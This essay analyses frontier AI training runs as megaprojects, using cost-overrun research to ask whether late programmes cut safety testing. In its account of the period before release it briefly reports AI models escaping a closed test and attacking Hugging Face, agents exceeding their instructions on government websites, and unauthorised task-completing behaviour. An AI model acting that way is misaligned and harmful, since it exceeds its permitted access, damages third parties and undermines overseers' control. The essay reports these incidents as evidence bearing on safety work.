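# Frontier AI training runs as megaprojects, and what this means for safety investment

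## Megaprojects, training runs and the proposed link to safety

Frontier training runs produce the most capable AI models. Each run is a continuous computation that uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and a few other companies carry out the largest runs, in data centres that cost billions of dollars to build. Projects of similar size in other industries, such as railways, power stations and weapons programmes, tend to cost more and take longer than planned, and some have cut testing to make up lost time.

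A developer whose billion-dollar training run is late may cut safety testing to meet its release date. Suppose a company plans to finish training a model in January, test it through February and release it on 1 March, but training overruns by three weeks. The company can delay the release, pay for more chips and staff, release a weaker model than planned, or cancel the model. It can also do four weeks of testing in one. Testing is how a developer learns whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or behaves in ways that nobody intended, so shortening it saves time but makes the release less safe.

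### What counts as a megaproject

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies the management of large projects at Oxford, gave the usual definition of megaprojects. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) describes them as complex ventures that typically cost a billion dollars or more, take many years, involve many public and private parties and affect millions of people. His examples include new aircraft, particle accelerators and national computer systems for health records, so being software does not disqualify a model. The billion-dollar threshold is a rough guide, and *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) collects objections to it, including that a $100 million project can be a megaproject in some settings and that the threshold should depend on the size of a country's economy.

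A megaproject goes through five stages. Its promoters propose it, with an estimate of the cost and a completion date. A government or a board approves it based on that estimate. Contractors build it, engineers test whether the parts work together, and the builder hands it over to whoever will run it. Testing comes near the end, so delays in the earlier stages push it back.

Crossrail, the railway under London now called the Elizabeth line, is a familiar example. In 2010 its sponsors agreed on funding of £14.8 billion and an opening in December 2018. According to the National Audit Office's *Completing Crossrail* (2019), the company building it responded to delays by alternating construction with tests of trains and signals in early 2018, which took time from the construction crews and produced few useful results because the software was also late. The company didn't give up the opening date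 until August 2018. By December 2020 the funding had grown to £18.8 billion, and the central section was expected to open up to three and a half years late.

### How a frontier model is made

Work on a new model starts with experiments to find better training methods, and safety research takes place alongside them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes three kinds of work in safety research. Alignment researchers try to give a model the goals its developers had in mind, interpretability researchers study how it works internally, and evaluators test what it can do and how it behaves. All three need chips that could otherwise serve customers or train a stronger model.

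The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes model development as a series of stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean the data. They can improve safety at this stage by filtering out examples that contain dangerous knowledge, a step that is hard to go back to once training has begun. Pretraining comes next. It is the broadest stage and uses the most compute, as the model learns from billions or trillions of examples. The result is a base model whose weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, are worth stealing, so safety work at this stage includes security against theft.

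Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which developers reward the model for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. They use it to improve models at mathematics and programming and to bring their behaviour closer to what people want, so the same technique serves capability and safety. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. They then build the model into a product, often with filters that block harmful requests and answers, and monitor how it behaves once people use it.

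A developer's own staff test and use a model between training and public release, a period that outsiders seldom see and that carries its own risks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in search of material to complete the test. *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) reports the company's conclusion that more capable models are also riskier to build and test, even before anyone outside the company can use them. Evaluating a model in the last weeks before release is too late to address such dangers, so some safety work has to be ready before a run starts, and some before anyone in the company uses the model.

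By the time a run falls behind, the developer has already filtered the data but has not yet done the evaluations before release or any repairs based on their results. If delays harm safety work, most of the harm should therefore appear in those later stages.

### The run, the programme and the build-out

People who compare AI with megaprojects often mean different things. Some mean a single run, which is one continuous stage of training on one cluster of chips. Others mean a model programme, which is all the work behind one model: experiments, failed runs, final runs, evaluation and safeguards. Others mean the compute build-out, which is the data centres, chips and power contracts that many runs and products depend on.

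*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that building a cluster costs roughly ten times as much as a training run on it, and compares such projects to oil fields and gas terminals that have cost $20 billion to $50 billion. On that estimate, building a cluster can be a megaproject even when a training run on it costs too little to qualify.

They also differ in how easily a company can change its plans, and this difference matters more for the argument about safety. A developer that stops a run keeps the chips and can use them for something else, but money sunk in a building or a long lease is much harder to redirect. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use.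 In the same filing, Anthropic warns investors that it may end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

So a finding about one scale may not apply to another. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, it stopped one type of training on its newest models. A decision like that doesn't change data centres or power contracts. Pressure at one scale can still affect another, though. A company that owes rent on a half-idle data centre has a reason to hurry its next product, even if the training run behind that product went to plan.

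### The proposed chain

A late project has several ways out, and testing suffers most when the others are shut. The proposed link between megaprojects and safety is an account of how they come to be shut:

1. The developer's estimates of money, time and computing power are too low.
2. Its contingency, the reserve for problems that planners expect but cannot name in advance, is too small to cover the difference.
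3. The money already spent makes it unwilling to stop.
4. The deadline stays where it was.
5. Testing and safety work absorb the loss.

This chain is an argument by analogy, not an established fact about AI, and its parts come from different literatures. The early links are the best supported. In Flyvbjerg's large database of projects, 91.5% ran over budget, over schedule or both, according to *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a strategy+business review of a later book of his. Flyvbjerg also lists inadequate contingencies among the usual traits of megaprojects, along with early "lock-in" to one concept and, later, escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course because of what has already gone into it. He borrows a description of megaprojects as "easy to begin and difficult and expensive to stop". His account covers overruns, delays and disappointing benefits,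 but he does not argue that late projects cut their tests. The evidence for that step comes from audits and inquiries into particular railways, weapons and spacecraft, not AI developers.

The five links may each be plausible and still be unlikely to all hold. If each held in 70% of cases, independently of the rest, all five would hold together in about one case in six. That estimate is probably too low, because the links are probably correlated. Managers who underestimate the work, for example, are likely to underestimate the reserve too. The outcome also doesn't need every link, since a fixed date and a late start are enough to reduce the time for testing, whatever the company has spent.

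### What would count for and against each link

| Link | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Low estimates | Programmes regularly need more money, time or computing power than the developer's own plan at approval | Results fall about evenly above and below the plan |
| Small reserves | The reserve runs out before the final evaluation begins | Some of the reserve remains at the end, or the developer easily borrows chips from other work |
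| Reluctance to stop | A developer continues a run whose remaining benefits no longer justify its remaining costs | Developers abandon expensive runs when the prospects worsen |
| Fixed deadline | The release date holds while the remaining work grows | The date moves by about as much as the work has slipped |
| Cuts to testing | The later a programme runs, the less time, staff or computing power its evaluation gets | Late programmes test as thoroughly as punctual ones |

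Some of these observations are hard for outsiders to make. For the first link, the relevant estimate is the one the developer used when it decided to go ahead, which companies rarely publish. A public launch date is a poor substitute because a company may announce one only when it is nearly sure of meeting it.

People can easily mistake a reasonable decision to continue a project for reluctance to stop it. Sunk cost, the part of past spending that no later decision can recover, should not affect the choice to continue, but a half-finished project may still be worth finishing. The National Audit Office judged in 2019 that there was "no going back" for Crossrail. Nearly £16 billion had been spent by then, but the tunnels were also complete, some of the trains were already in service, and London's transport authority was relying on income from fares, so someone who ignored the past spending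 might also have chosen to continue.

AI developers have shown that they can at least halt. OpenAI's August 2026 statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, attributed a halt to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack abilities in the company's own risk framework. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents exceeded their instructions on US government websites. This was its second halt in three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). These halts are evidence that a company can interrupt an expensive run. They are weaker evidence against escalation of commitment, because OpenAI said it would resume once it had additional safeguards. Troubled megaprojects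 also pause. Flyvbjerg describes a common cycle in which a project breaks down, its managers stop and reorganise it, and then they carry on. A developer permanently abandoning a run would be stronger evidence against escalation.

Recent delays are also evidence against the fixed deadline. In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Two months later Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic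 also moved more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to safety-related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), the opposite of what the chain would lead one to expect.

In both cases, though, concern about safety caused the delay. The chain instead describes what managers do with the testing period when a programme is already late for some other reason, such as faulty chips or a failed run. Anthropic made its decision before pretraining had begun, when it had spent little on that run and had no lost weeks to recover. These episodes show that developers will accept a delay for safety's sake, at a time of strong public pressure to do so. They are much weaker evidence of how a developer behaves when a programme is already late and safety work would delay it further.

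Testing can be cut because of crowding out or schedule pressure. Crowding out is a fall in one activity's resources because another activity demands more. Gan's model of a developer assumes that 50 percent of computing power goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. With those shares, a 10 percent overrun in capability research takes five percentage points of the total, which is the entire safety share or a ninth of the customer share. A modest overrun could therefore use up all the computing power for safety research, but a developer gains little by taking such a small amount. Schedule pressure is the gap between the time the remaining work needs and the time left before the deadline. It gives developers a stronger reason to cut testing, because testing is often the last step before a finished model's release, and each day cut can bring the release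 a day closer. The analogy with megaprojects is therefore more likely to hold for testing time than for computing power.

Even a clear case of shortened testing would not prove the chain, since competition between developers could produce the same result. Amodei gives this explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls such a race "very real", though he thinks competition over safety can counteract it. If the race is the cause, developers should test least when a rival is about to release something, whether or not their own work is on schedule. If the cause is the way large projects go wrong, testing should shrink as a programme slips, even with no rival close behind. Since every leading developer now has close rivals, the most useful comparison is between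 on-time and late programmes within the same company.

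## How far a training run resembles a megaproject

The cost of a railway is everything its owners spent to build it. The cost of a training run is harder to define, because the AI developer also uses the chips for other work before and after the run. Whether the run counts as a megaproject can depend on how much of the chips' price is included in its cost.

### What a run costs

The most detailed public estimates of training costs come from the research group Epoch AI and Stanford University. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) count the value that chips, servers and networking lose during a run, plus the electricity. Across 45 models, each among the ten largest by training compute at its release, the cost of the final run had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1).

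Cottier and colleagues also estimated what the same work would cost at cloud rental prices. By this method, costs grew at nearly the same rate, 2.6-fold a year, but were about twice as high on average. This overstates the cost for a developer that owns its chips. For four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, they added the cost of experiments and research staff. Hardware made up 47–67% of the total, staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. Most of this money therefore goes to chips and researchers that the developer can also use for its next model.

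Cottier and colleagues extrapolated from the trend that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The projection is sensitive to the growth rate. If a run cost $70 million in 2024, its 2027 successor would cost about $970 million at 2.4-fold annual growth, $560 million at the bottom of the confidence interval, and $2.1 billion at the top.

Under the main method, a cluster can pass the billion-dollar threshold for a megaproject even when a training run on it does not. Suppose a developer buys a cluster for $4 billion and writes it off evenly over four years. The cluster then costs $1 billion a year, or about $2.74 million a day, and a run that occupies all of it for 90 days costs about $247 million. For the run to reach $1 billion, it would have to last a whole year, or the cluster would have to cost about $16 billion. Using cloud prices would roughly double the cost of the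 run, to about half the threshold.

This method understates how much a company risks when it builds a cluster mainly for one model. Glenn Lockwood, who worked on Microsoft's training clusters at the time, recalls in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026) that Microsoft spent billions on a machine designed to train the successor to GPT-4. OpenAI released that model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025 and had withdrawn it by July. When Microsoft approved the machine, it was risking the full price, regardless of how much of it an accountant would later charge to the training run. But Microsoft still had the machine after OpenAI withdrew the model.

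More recent figures suggest that many runs used less compute than outsiders had assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on how the company's models have improved in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post.

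A formula from Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turns that number into money:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per chip per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining, on chips that have a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour each. On those assumptions, 10^26 operations cost between $120 million and $560 million. The true cost for a Claude model could be lower, because newer chips perform more operations per dollar, or higher, because RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining.

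Kaplan's "most" allows for exceptions, and the largest models are the most likely exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the pretraining run Anthropic postponed to January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, fifteen times the earlier figure. At the prices above, it would cost at least $1.8 billion. This estimate combines one commenter's guess with prices for older chips, so it shows only that a single run could plausibly pass the threshold soon.

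### Experiments, failed runs and the rest of the programme

The final run is a small part of what a developer spends on research computing. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending. Denain and Wu compared those disclosures with their own estimates of what the companies' final runs cost, assuming the computing was paid for one quarter before the model's release. They estimated that final runs made up 22.6% of research computing spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the share at OpenAI in 2024 at 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion.

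These are three observations with wide margins of error. Much of the uncertainty about MiniMax comes from one video model, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model's family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The shares also measure spending rather than computation, and experiments probably get fewer operations per dollar than final runs because chips sit idle between jobs.

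In an earlier paper, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) assumed nearly the opposite. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training as on research in 2024, and called this the coarsest of their inputs. The two figures may differ because a training budget can include trial runs and models that the company never releases, while Denain and Wu count only the final runs of released models.

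Logs from smaller developers support the lower share. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the computing used to build Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Final runs took 18% of the chip-hours, and development, meaning experiments and failed runs, took the other 82%. The same team had put development at about half of the total for earlier models. It attributes the increase to the extra stages developers now add after pretraining, each of which requires its own trial and error. Development took over 91% of the computing in every post-training stage, compared with 68.5% in pretraining.

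Novelty widens the gap between the computing used for a whole project and the computing used for its final training run. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of 3,534 training runs for Moshi, a speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai developed over nine months. Final runs took less than 4% of the computing, while debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. Developing Moshi's language component, which was fairly standard, took about 6.5 times as much computing as its final training. For the main speech model, which had few precedents, the ratio was about 40. Olmo 3 and Moshi are both far smaller than frontier models, so the exact ratios may not carry over, but the ratio probably also rises with novelty in frontier models.

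Dividing the $247 million cost of the run in the example by Denain and Wu's three shares gives a research computing cost of $1.1 billion to $2.6 billion, excluding salaries. Some of that would pay for basic research that serves several models, so not all of it should be counted towards one. Still, a frontier model programme can pass the megaproject threshold when its largest run costs a quarter of the threshold. If the programme goes over budget, the cause is more likely to be researchers needing extra attempts than one long run taking longer than planned.

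### How long a run lasts

Large railways and power stations often take a decade to build, but a training run takes less than a year. Chips and training methods improve so quickly that, past a certain length, a developer would get a better model by waiting and doing a shorter run with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that this limit is about nine months. In its sample of 38 leading language models released after 2020, training time grew by about 40% a year, and at that rate it would reach the limit around 2027.

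Lockwood, by contrast, profiled a couple of dozen production runs at VAST, the data-storage company where he now works, and found that many lasted hours or days. Developers can shorten a run by spreading the data over more chips, so a job that takes a month on 10,000 chips takes about three days on 100,000. The chips cost roughly the same either way, but staff don't have to monitor the run around the clock for weeks, and they find out sooner if it has failed. Lockwood does not identify the developers, describes the models as moderately sized, and warns that his talk mixes fact with extrapolation and opinion. His data are good evidence that many commercial runs are short, but weak evidence about the largest pretraining runs.

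Delays to even a short run can disrupt testing. If a run planned for 90 days takes 50% longer, it finishes about six weeks late. That would be a minor delay for a railway project, but it could be longer than the whole period a developer has set aside for evaluation.

### Why a run is easier to correct than a tunnel

Unlike a crew that has bored a tunnel in the wrong place, engineers who find a mistake in a training run can often undo it, because they save the model's state at regular intervals. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, holds the model's weights and whatever else the software needs to continue from that point. On the $4 billion cluster, an hour of computing costs about $114,000, so a crash three hours after the last checkpoint wastes about $340,000.

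Mistakes cost more the longer they go unnoticed. If engineers discover that faulty data has been damaging the model for three weeks, going back to a sound checkpoint throws away about $58 million of computing and sets the schedule back three weeks. Checkpoints therefore do more to limit cost overruns than to prevent delays, and delays are the greater threat to testing.

A checkpoint is also a working model, though weaker than the finished version would be. A developer that stops early can release the checkpoint, or train it further months later, whereas a half-built tunnel can't carry trains. Nesov suspects from the published data that Anthropic and OpenAI both resume training in this way, so that several products may come from different points in one long sequence of training.

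Developers can also rehearse a run on a small scale. They train a series of small models and measure the loss of each, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as computing power grows, and researchers call such a curve a scaling law. A simple version is

L = E + A ÷ C^α

where L is the loss and C is the computing power. E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing would remove. Researchers estimate E, A and α from the small runs and use them to forecast the large one. If α were 0.05, for example, a hundredfold increase in computing power would cut the removable part of the loss by about a fifth.

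The forecast helps a developer decide whether the full run is worth its cost, and engineers can compare the actual loss with it during the run. The small experiments behind the forecast use little computing power. Whitfill and Wu point out that if results carry over from experiments a thousandth of the size, the computing power for one frontier run is enough for a thousand experiments. The builders of a long tunnel can sample the ground beforehand, but they cannot dig a thousand small tunnels to test their plans.

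Finally, the hardware has other uses. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX has begun renting some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Moving chips between tasks within a company can be even simpler. Most of the computing in RL goes to generating answers to be scored, which Morrison and colleagues describe as functionally identical to serving a model on a large scale. A developer that stops an RL run can therefore use many of the same chips to serve customers, so it loses much less by stopping than the builder of a half-finished bridge would.

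### What the forecasts miss

Scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict a model's capabilities. Pretraining loss does not depend on the RL that follows, as Kaplan stresses, and RL now accounts for much of the difference between models. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Radar Digital, which reports these scores, cautions that the two companies measure loss on different data and that the index combines results from different test settings. The Sonnet comparison is stronger because all three models come from one company.

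Predicting danger is harder still. Bengio and colleagues warn that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and that pre-release tests do not reliably show how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. A developer can therefore finish a run on time, with the loss it forecast, and then find during evaluation that the model has an ability nobody planned for. Dealing with that ability may take new safeguards or more training that the developer could not have scheduled. In this respect, training runs resemble megaprojects more closely than the neat curves suggest, because Crossrail's builders also found some of their worst problems when they tested trains, signals and software together.

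Training runs can also fail in ways that small rehearsals do not reveal. The largest runs often use the newest chips, along with new processors, networking and packaging. According to Lockwood, rare faults that the manufacturers' tests missed appear once training begins at full scale, and the error messages may be ones that nobody has seen before. Specialists then have to find the cause while the developer pays for the whole cluster, even when it is not working. Some models also start training stably but later begin to learn in a direction from which they never recover. This is another reason to prefer a run of a few days, since a failure then wastes days instead of weeks.

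### Which scale fits best

| Feature | Typical megaproject | Training run | Model programme | Compute build-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1 billion or more | Often hundreds of millions of dollars; the largest may pass $1 billion | Probably over $1 billion at leading developers | Billions to tens of billions of dollars |
| Duration | Many years | Hours to months | Several months or longer | A few years per site |
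| Divisibility | Low: half a tunnel carries no trains | Moderate: a checkpoint is a weaker but working model | High: many separate runs, though a few use most of the computing | Moderate: owners can open a site in stages |
| Reversibility | Very low | High for computing, none for lost time | High until release; a developer can drop a method or a model | Low for buildings and long leases, higher for chips |
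| Novelty | Varies from standard designs to new technology | High when the chips or the scale are new | High, especially for new training methods | Moderate: familiar buildings, new chips and very large power supplies |
| Parties | Many, both public and private | Usually the developer and the owner of the chips | The developer, data suppliers and outside evaluators | Developers, cloud companies, builders, chip makers, power companies, lenders and governments |

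The compute build-out fits the analogy best. Microsoft bought land for its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in 2023, announced the project in 2024 and was due to finish it in 2026. Lockwood describes the design as a 450-megawatt machine with hundreds of thousands of chips. Gemini Ultra needed about 35 megawatts. Most of the money also goes to the build-out. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the prices worked out above, a run of 10^26 operations would cost between 1% and 6% of that.

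A build-out also involves many parties, each able to delay the others. A power company may be late with a grid connection after the chips have arrived, and a tenant may have promised its own customers capacity that the building cannot yet supply. In a training run, by contrast, the staff can agree among themselves to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

The single run fits the definition of a megaproject worst. It is usually too cheap and always too short, and engineers can stop it or repeat part of it without abandoning the rest. GPT-4.5 is a partial exception because it was a very large run on a machine built for the purpose. If the biggest runs of 2027 cost more than $1 billion each, they will be large enough to qualify but still much easier to reverse than a tunnel.

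A model programme falls between a single training run and the build-out in how closely it resembles a megaproject. It can cost as much as a megaproject, and its novelty makes the work hard to estimate, but it consists of many runs that a developer can cancel separately. The programme matters most for safety because it includes evaluation and safeguards. Evidence from railways and power stations applies most directly to the build-out, which involves little safety testing of models, so it needs more caution when applied to the programme, where most of that testing takes place.

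## Why estimates fail and how reserves are used up

Evaluation in a model programme can go ahead as planned if the earlier work stays within its estimate or the reserve covers the overrun. AI developers rarely publish their plans, so the best evidence comes from other industries, where researchers have compared the estimates and final costs of thousands of projects. Their results indicate roughly how often estimates are too low and how large a reserve would have been enough.

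### How far projects overrun

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) is one of the largest comparisons of cost overruns, covering 11,011 projects of 23 types in 126 countries. It measures overrun as the percentage by which a project's actual cost, adjusted for inflation, exceeds the estimate at the final decision to invest. A railway approved at $1 billion that ends up costing $1.4 billion in the same prices has an overrun of 40%. Thirteen of the types are shown below.

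| Project type | Number of projects | Mean cost overrun | Share that overran by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Defence | 115 | 52% | 20% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
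| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

The averages at both ends of the table come from small samples, but a separate dataset gives a similar ranking. Benjamin Sovacool, Hanee Ryu and colleagues at Boston University studied 662 energy projects built between 1936 and 2024. In a summary for the university, Hurley reports that nuclear plants had a mean overrun of 102.5% and that builders often finished solar farms and transmission lines early or under budget. The average project cost 40% more than planned and took almost two years longer.

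Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that their figures are too low, because organisations that keep good records and share them are probably better managed than most. The figures could also be too high, because their sources include auditors' reports, and auditors often choose troubled projects.

The averages also make going over budget look more common than it is. Of the 11,011 projects, 5,596 (51%) cost more than estimated. Flyvbjerg's figure of 91.5% is higher because it also counts projects that were late but not over budget.

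### Why the average IT project is misleading

Of the 23 project types, IT is the closest to a model programme, since both produce software. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) compared IT with the other 22 types and concluded that it has the most extreme overruns. Only about 41% of IT projects went over budget, compared with 97% of nuclear power projects, according to Percival's summary of the findings in *When IT Projects Go Wild*. But the 18% of IT projects that overran by more than half had an average overrun of 453%.

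That minority accounts for more than the entire average IT overrun. It makes up 18% of projects and overran by 453% on average, which adds about 83 percentage points to an overall mean of only 73%. The other four-fifths must therefore have come in about 12% under budget on average.

An earlier study by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), found the same pattern in the estimates and final costs of 4,677 IT projects. The median project finished on budget, but the mean overrun was 80%. In the worst case, a small job to customise workflow software had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000. To explain such cases, the study used a computer simulation of a system with interdependent parts, where a fault in one part could set off a chain of faults in others. An AI model programme has similar dependencies. For example, if researchers find a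 flaw in the training data after pretraining, they may have to repeat the RL and the tests that followed.

The average IT cost overrun also varies widely between samples. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reports an average of 27% across 1,471 projects, a third of the later figure. Even in that sample, one in six projects had cost overruns averaging 200% and schedule overruns averaging almost 70%. The samples may have contained different kinds of projects, but a few more projects with extreme overruns are also enough to change the average substantially.

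Statisticians describe such data with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a very high cost falls slowly as the cost rises. If X is the actual cost divided by the estimate, then above some threshold m

P(X > x) = (m ÷ x)^α

A lower α means more extreme overruns. If α is above 2, the average overrun stabilizes as the sample grows. If it is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so the average stabilizes only slowly. If it is 1 or below, the mean is infinite too, and past averages are no guide to future ones.

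Percival gives an α of 0.92 for IT in the 2026 comparison, which would make the mean infinite. The 2022 study reported 2.3, but the exponent in its formula is α plus one, so the equivalent figure is 1.3 and the mean is finite. Among projects whose costs have already doubled, 12% would go on to reach ten times the estimate if α were 1.3, and 23% if it were 0.92. Either figure is a reason to plan for a small chance of disaster as well as for a typical project.

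These numbers may not apply directly to AI. Most of the IT projects in the 2022 study were small, with a median estimate of $0.7 million, and many were business systems for managing staff or supplies. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also left out cancelled projects, because organisations rarely record their final cost. They believe including these projects would make the results worse. But a company can cancel a project to avoid paying ten times its estimate, and an AI developer can cancel a run more easily than a hospital can abandon a half-installed records system.

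### Why solar farms stay on budget

Solar farms, wind farms, transmission lines and pipelines had the lowest average overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call these types "modular natives", because each consists of one basic unit repeated many times. A crew that has installed a thousand solar panels knows how long the next thousand will take, and one faulty panel does not affect the others. The 612 projects of these four types had a mean overrun of 12%, compared with 54% for the other types. The α for the four types was 2.63, so about 1.5% of projects that had doubled in cost would reach ten times the estimate.

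The comparison is partly circular. No accepted measure of modularity exists, so the researchers classified the top four project types in their own ranking as modular natives, then tested whether modular natives had lower overruns. Including IT also widens the gap, because it makes up more than half of the other group, and without it that group's mean overrun falls from 54% to about 33%. Still, modular projects had overruns well below even 33%, and the Boston University data show the same pattern for solar farms and transmission lines.

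A frontier model programme combines repetitive and bespoke work. Its chips are identical units in identical racks, like the panels in a solar farm. Its research is closer to a bespoke IT system, because nobody has trained that model before. The estimate for the chips should therefore be much more reliable than the estimate for the number of experiments.

### Why estimates are too low

Researchers agree that estimates are often too low but disagree about why. The dispute began with *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002). In its sample of 258 transport projects worth $90 billion, 86% went over budget, and the average overrun was 28%. The average was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

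The 2002 study argued that honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as planners gain experience. Instead, most of the estimates were too low, and the same team later found that the bias had stayed constant over 86 years of data. One explanation is optimism bias, the tendency to expect one's own project to go better than similar ones have. The other is deliberate understatement, in which promoters give a low figure because a realistic one would lose the vote or the grant. The 2002 study favoured the second explanation but did not claim to have proved it.

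The best evidence for deliberate understatement comes from interviews. Martin Wachs, who studied American transport planning, interviewed a planner who had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimates to satisfy a local politician competing for a federal grant. When the project went over budget, the politician blamed the planner's forecasts. Such interviews show that understatement happens, but they don't measure how much of the average overrun it causes.

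One-sided errors alone are weak evidence of lying, because the way sponsors choose projects can also produce them. Suppose ten projects will each cost $100 million. Honest estimators put half of them at $80 million and half at $120 million, so the estimates are right on average. If the sponsor approves only the five with the lowest estimates, every project it builds will overrun by 25%. An AI company that picks the most promising of many research proposals could make the same mistake without any deception.

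Peter Love, an Australian professor of construction management, and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui reject both optimism and deception as general explanations for cost overruns. They see a "lack of empirical evidence" for them, as quoted in TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*. They point instead to changes of scope, meaning what the project is supposed to deliver, between the first plan and completion. They also say that measuring from the decision to build inflates the overrun, and they prefer to measure from the signing of the contract.

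The measured overrun can depend heavily on which estimate serves as the baseline. Suppose a city approves a rail line at $1 billion, adds a station, signs a contract for $1.3 billion and finally pays $1.4 billion. The overrun is 40% from the decision to build but only 8% from the contract. For this reason, *The cost performance of transportation projects* (Love, Sing and colleagues, 2019) compares final costs with several successive estimates, using public-sector data from Hong Kong. The rejoinder *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) attributes the evidence for optimism bias to "methodological artifacts".

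Some other studies have found much smaller overruns. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013), a review, cites a study by Odeck that found an average overrun of 7.9%. It also cites Dutch research by Nijkamp and Ubbels, who found that estimates were between 0 and 20% too low. They blamed price rises, incomplete estimates and changes to the projects, and thought strategic behaviour had little effect.

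Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that the right baseline depends on the question. Measuring from the contract shows how well a contractor performed, while measuring from the decision to build shows whether the people who approved the project knew what it would cost. They added that in one of Love's own samples, 55 of 58 Australian projects went over budget even when measured from the contract. They accepted that scope changes drive up costs but denied that these changes are the root cause. In their view, an estimate that leaves no room for growth is biased, because planners know from experience that projects grow.

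Flyvbjerg's side has the better argument about which baseline to use for protecting tests. A company sets its reserve when it approves a programme, so the reserve has to cover everything afterwards, including changes of scope. Love's side is more persuasive about motives, because the statistics cannot distinguish between optimism, deception and honest changes of plan. The motive makes no difference to evaluators who lose two weeks, but it affects the remedy. Better forecasting methods can correct optimism, whereas someone who wants a low number can misuse any method.

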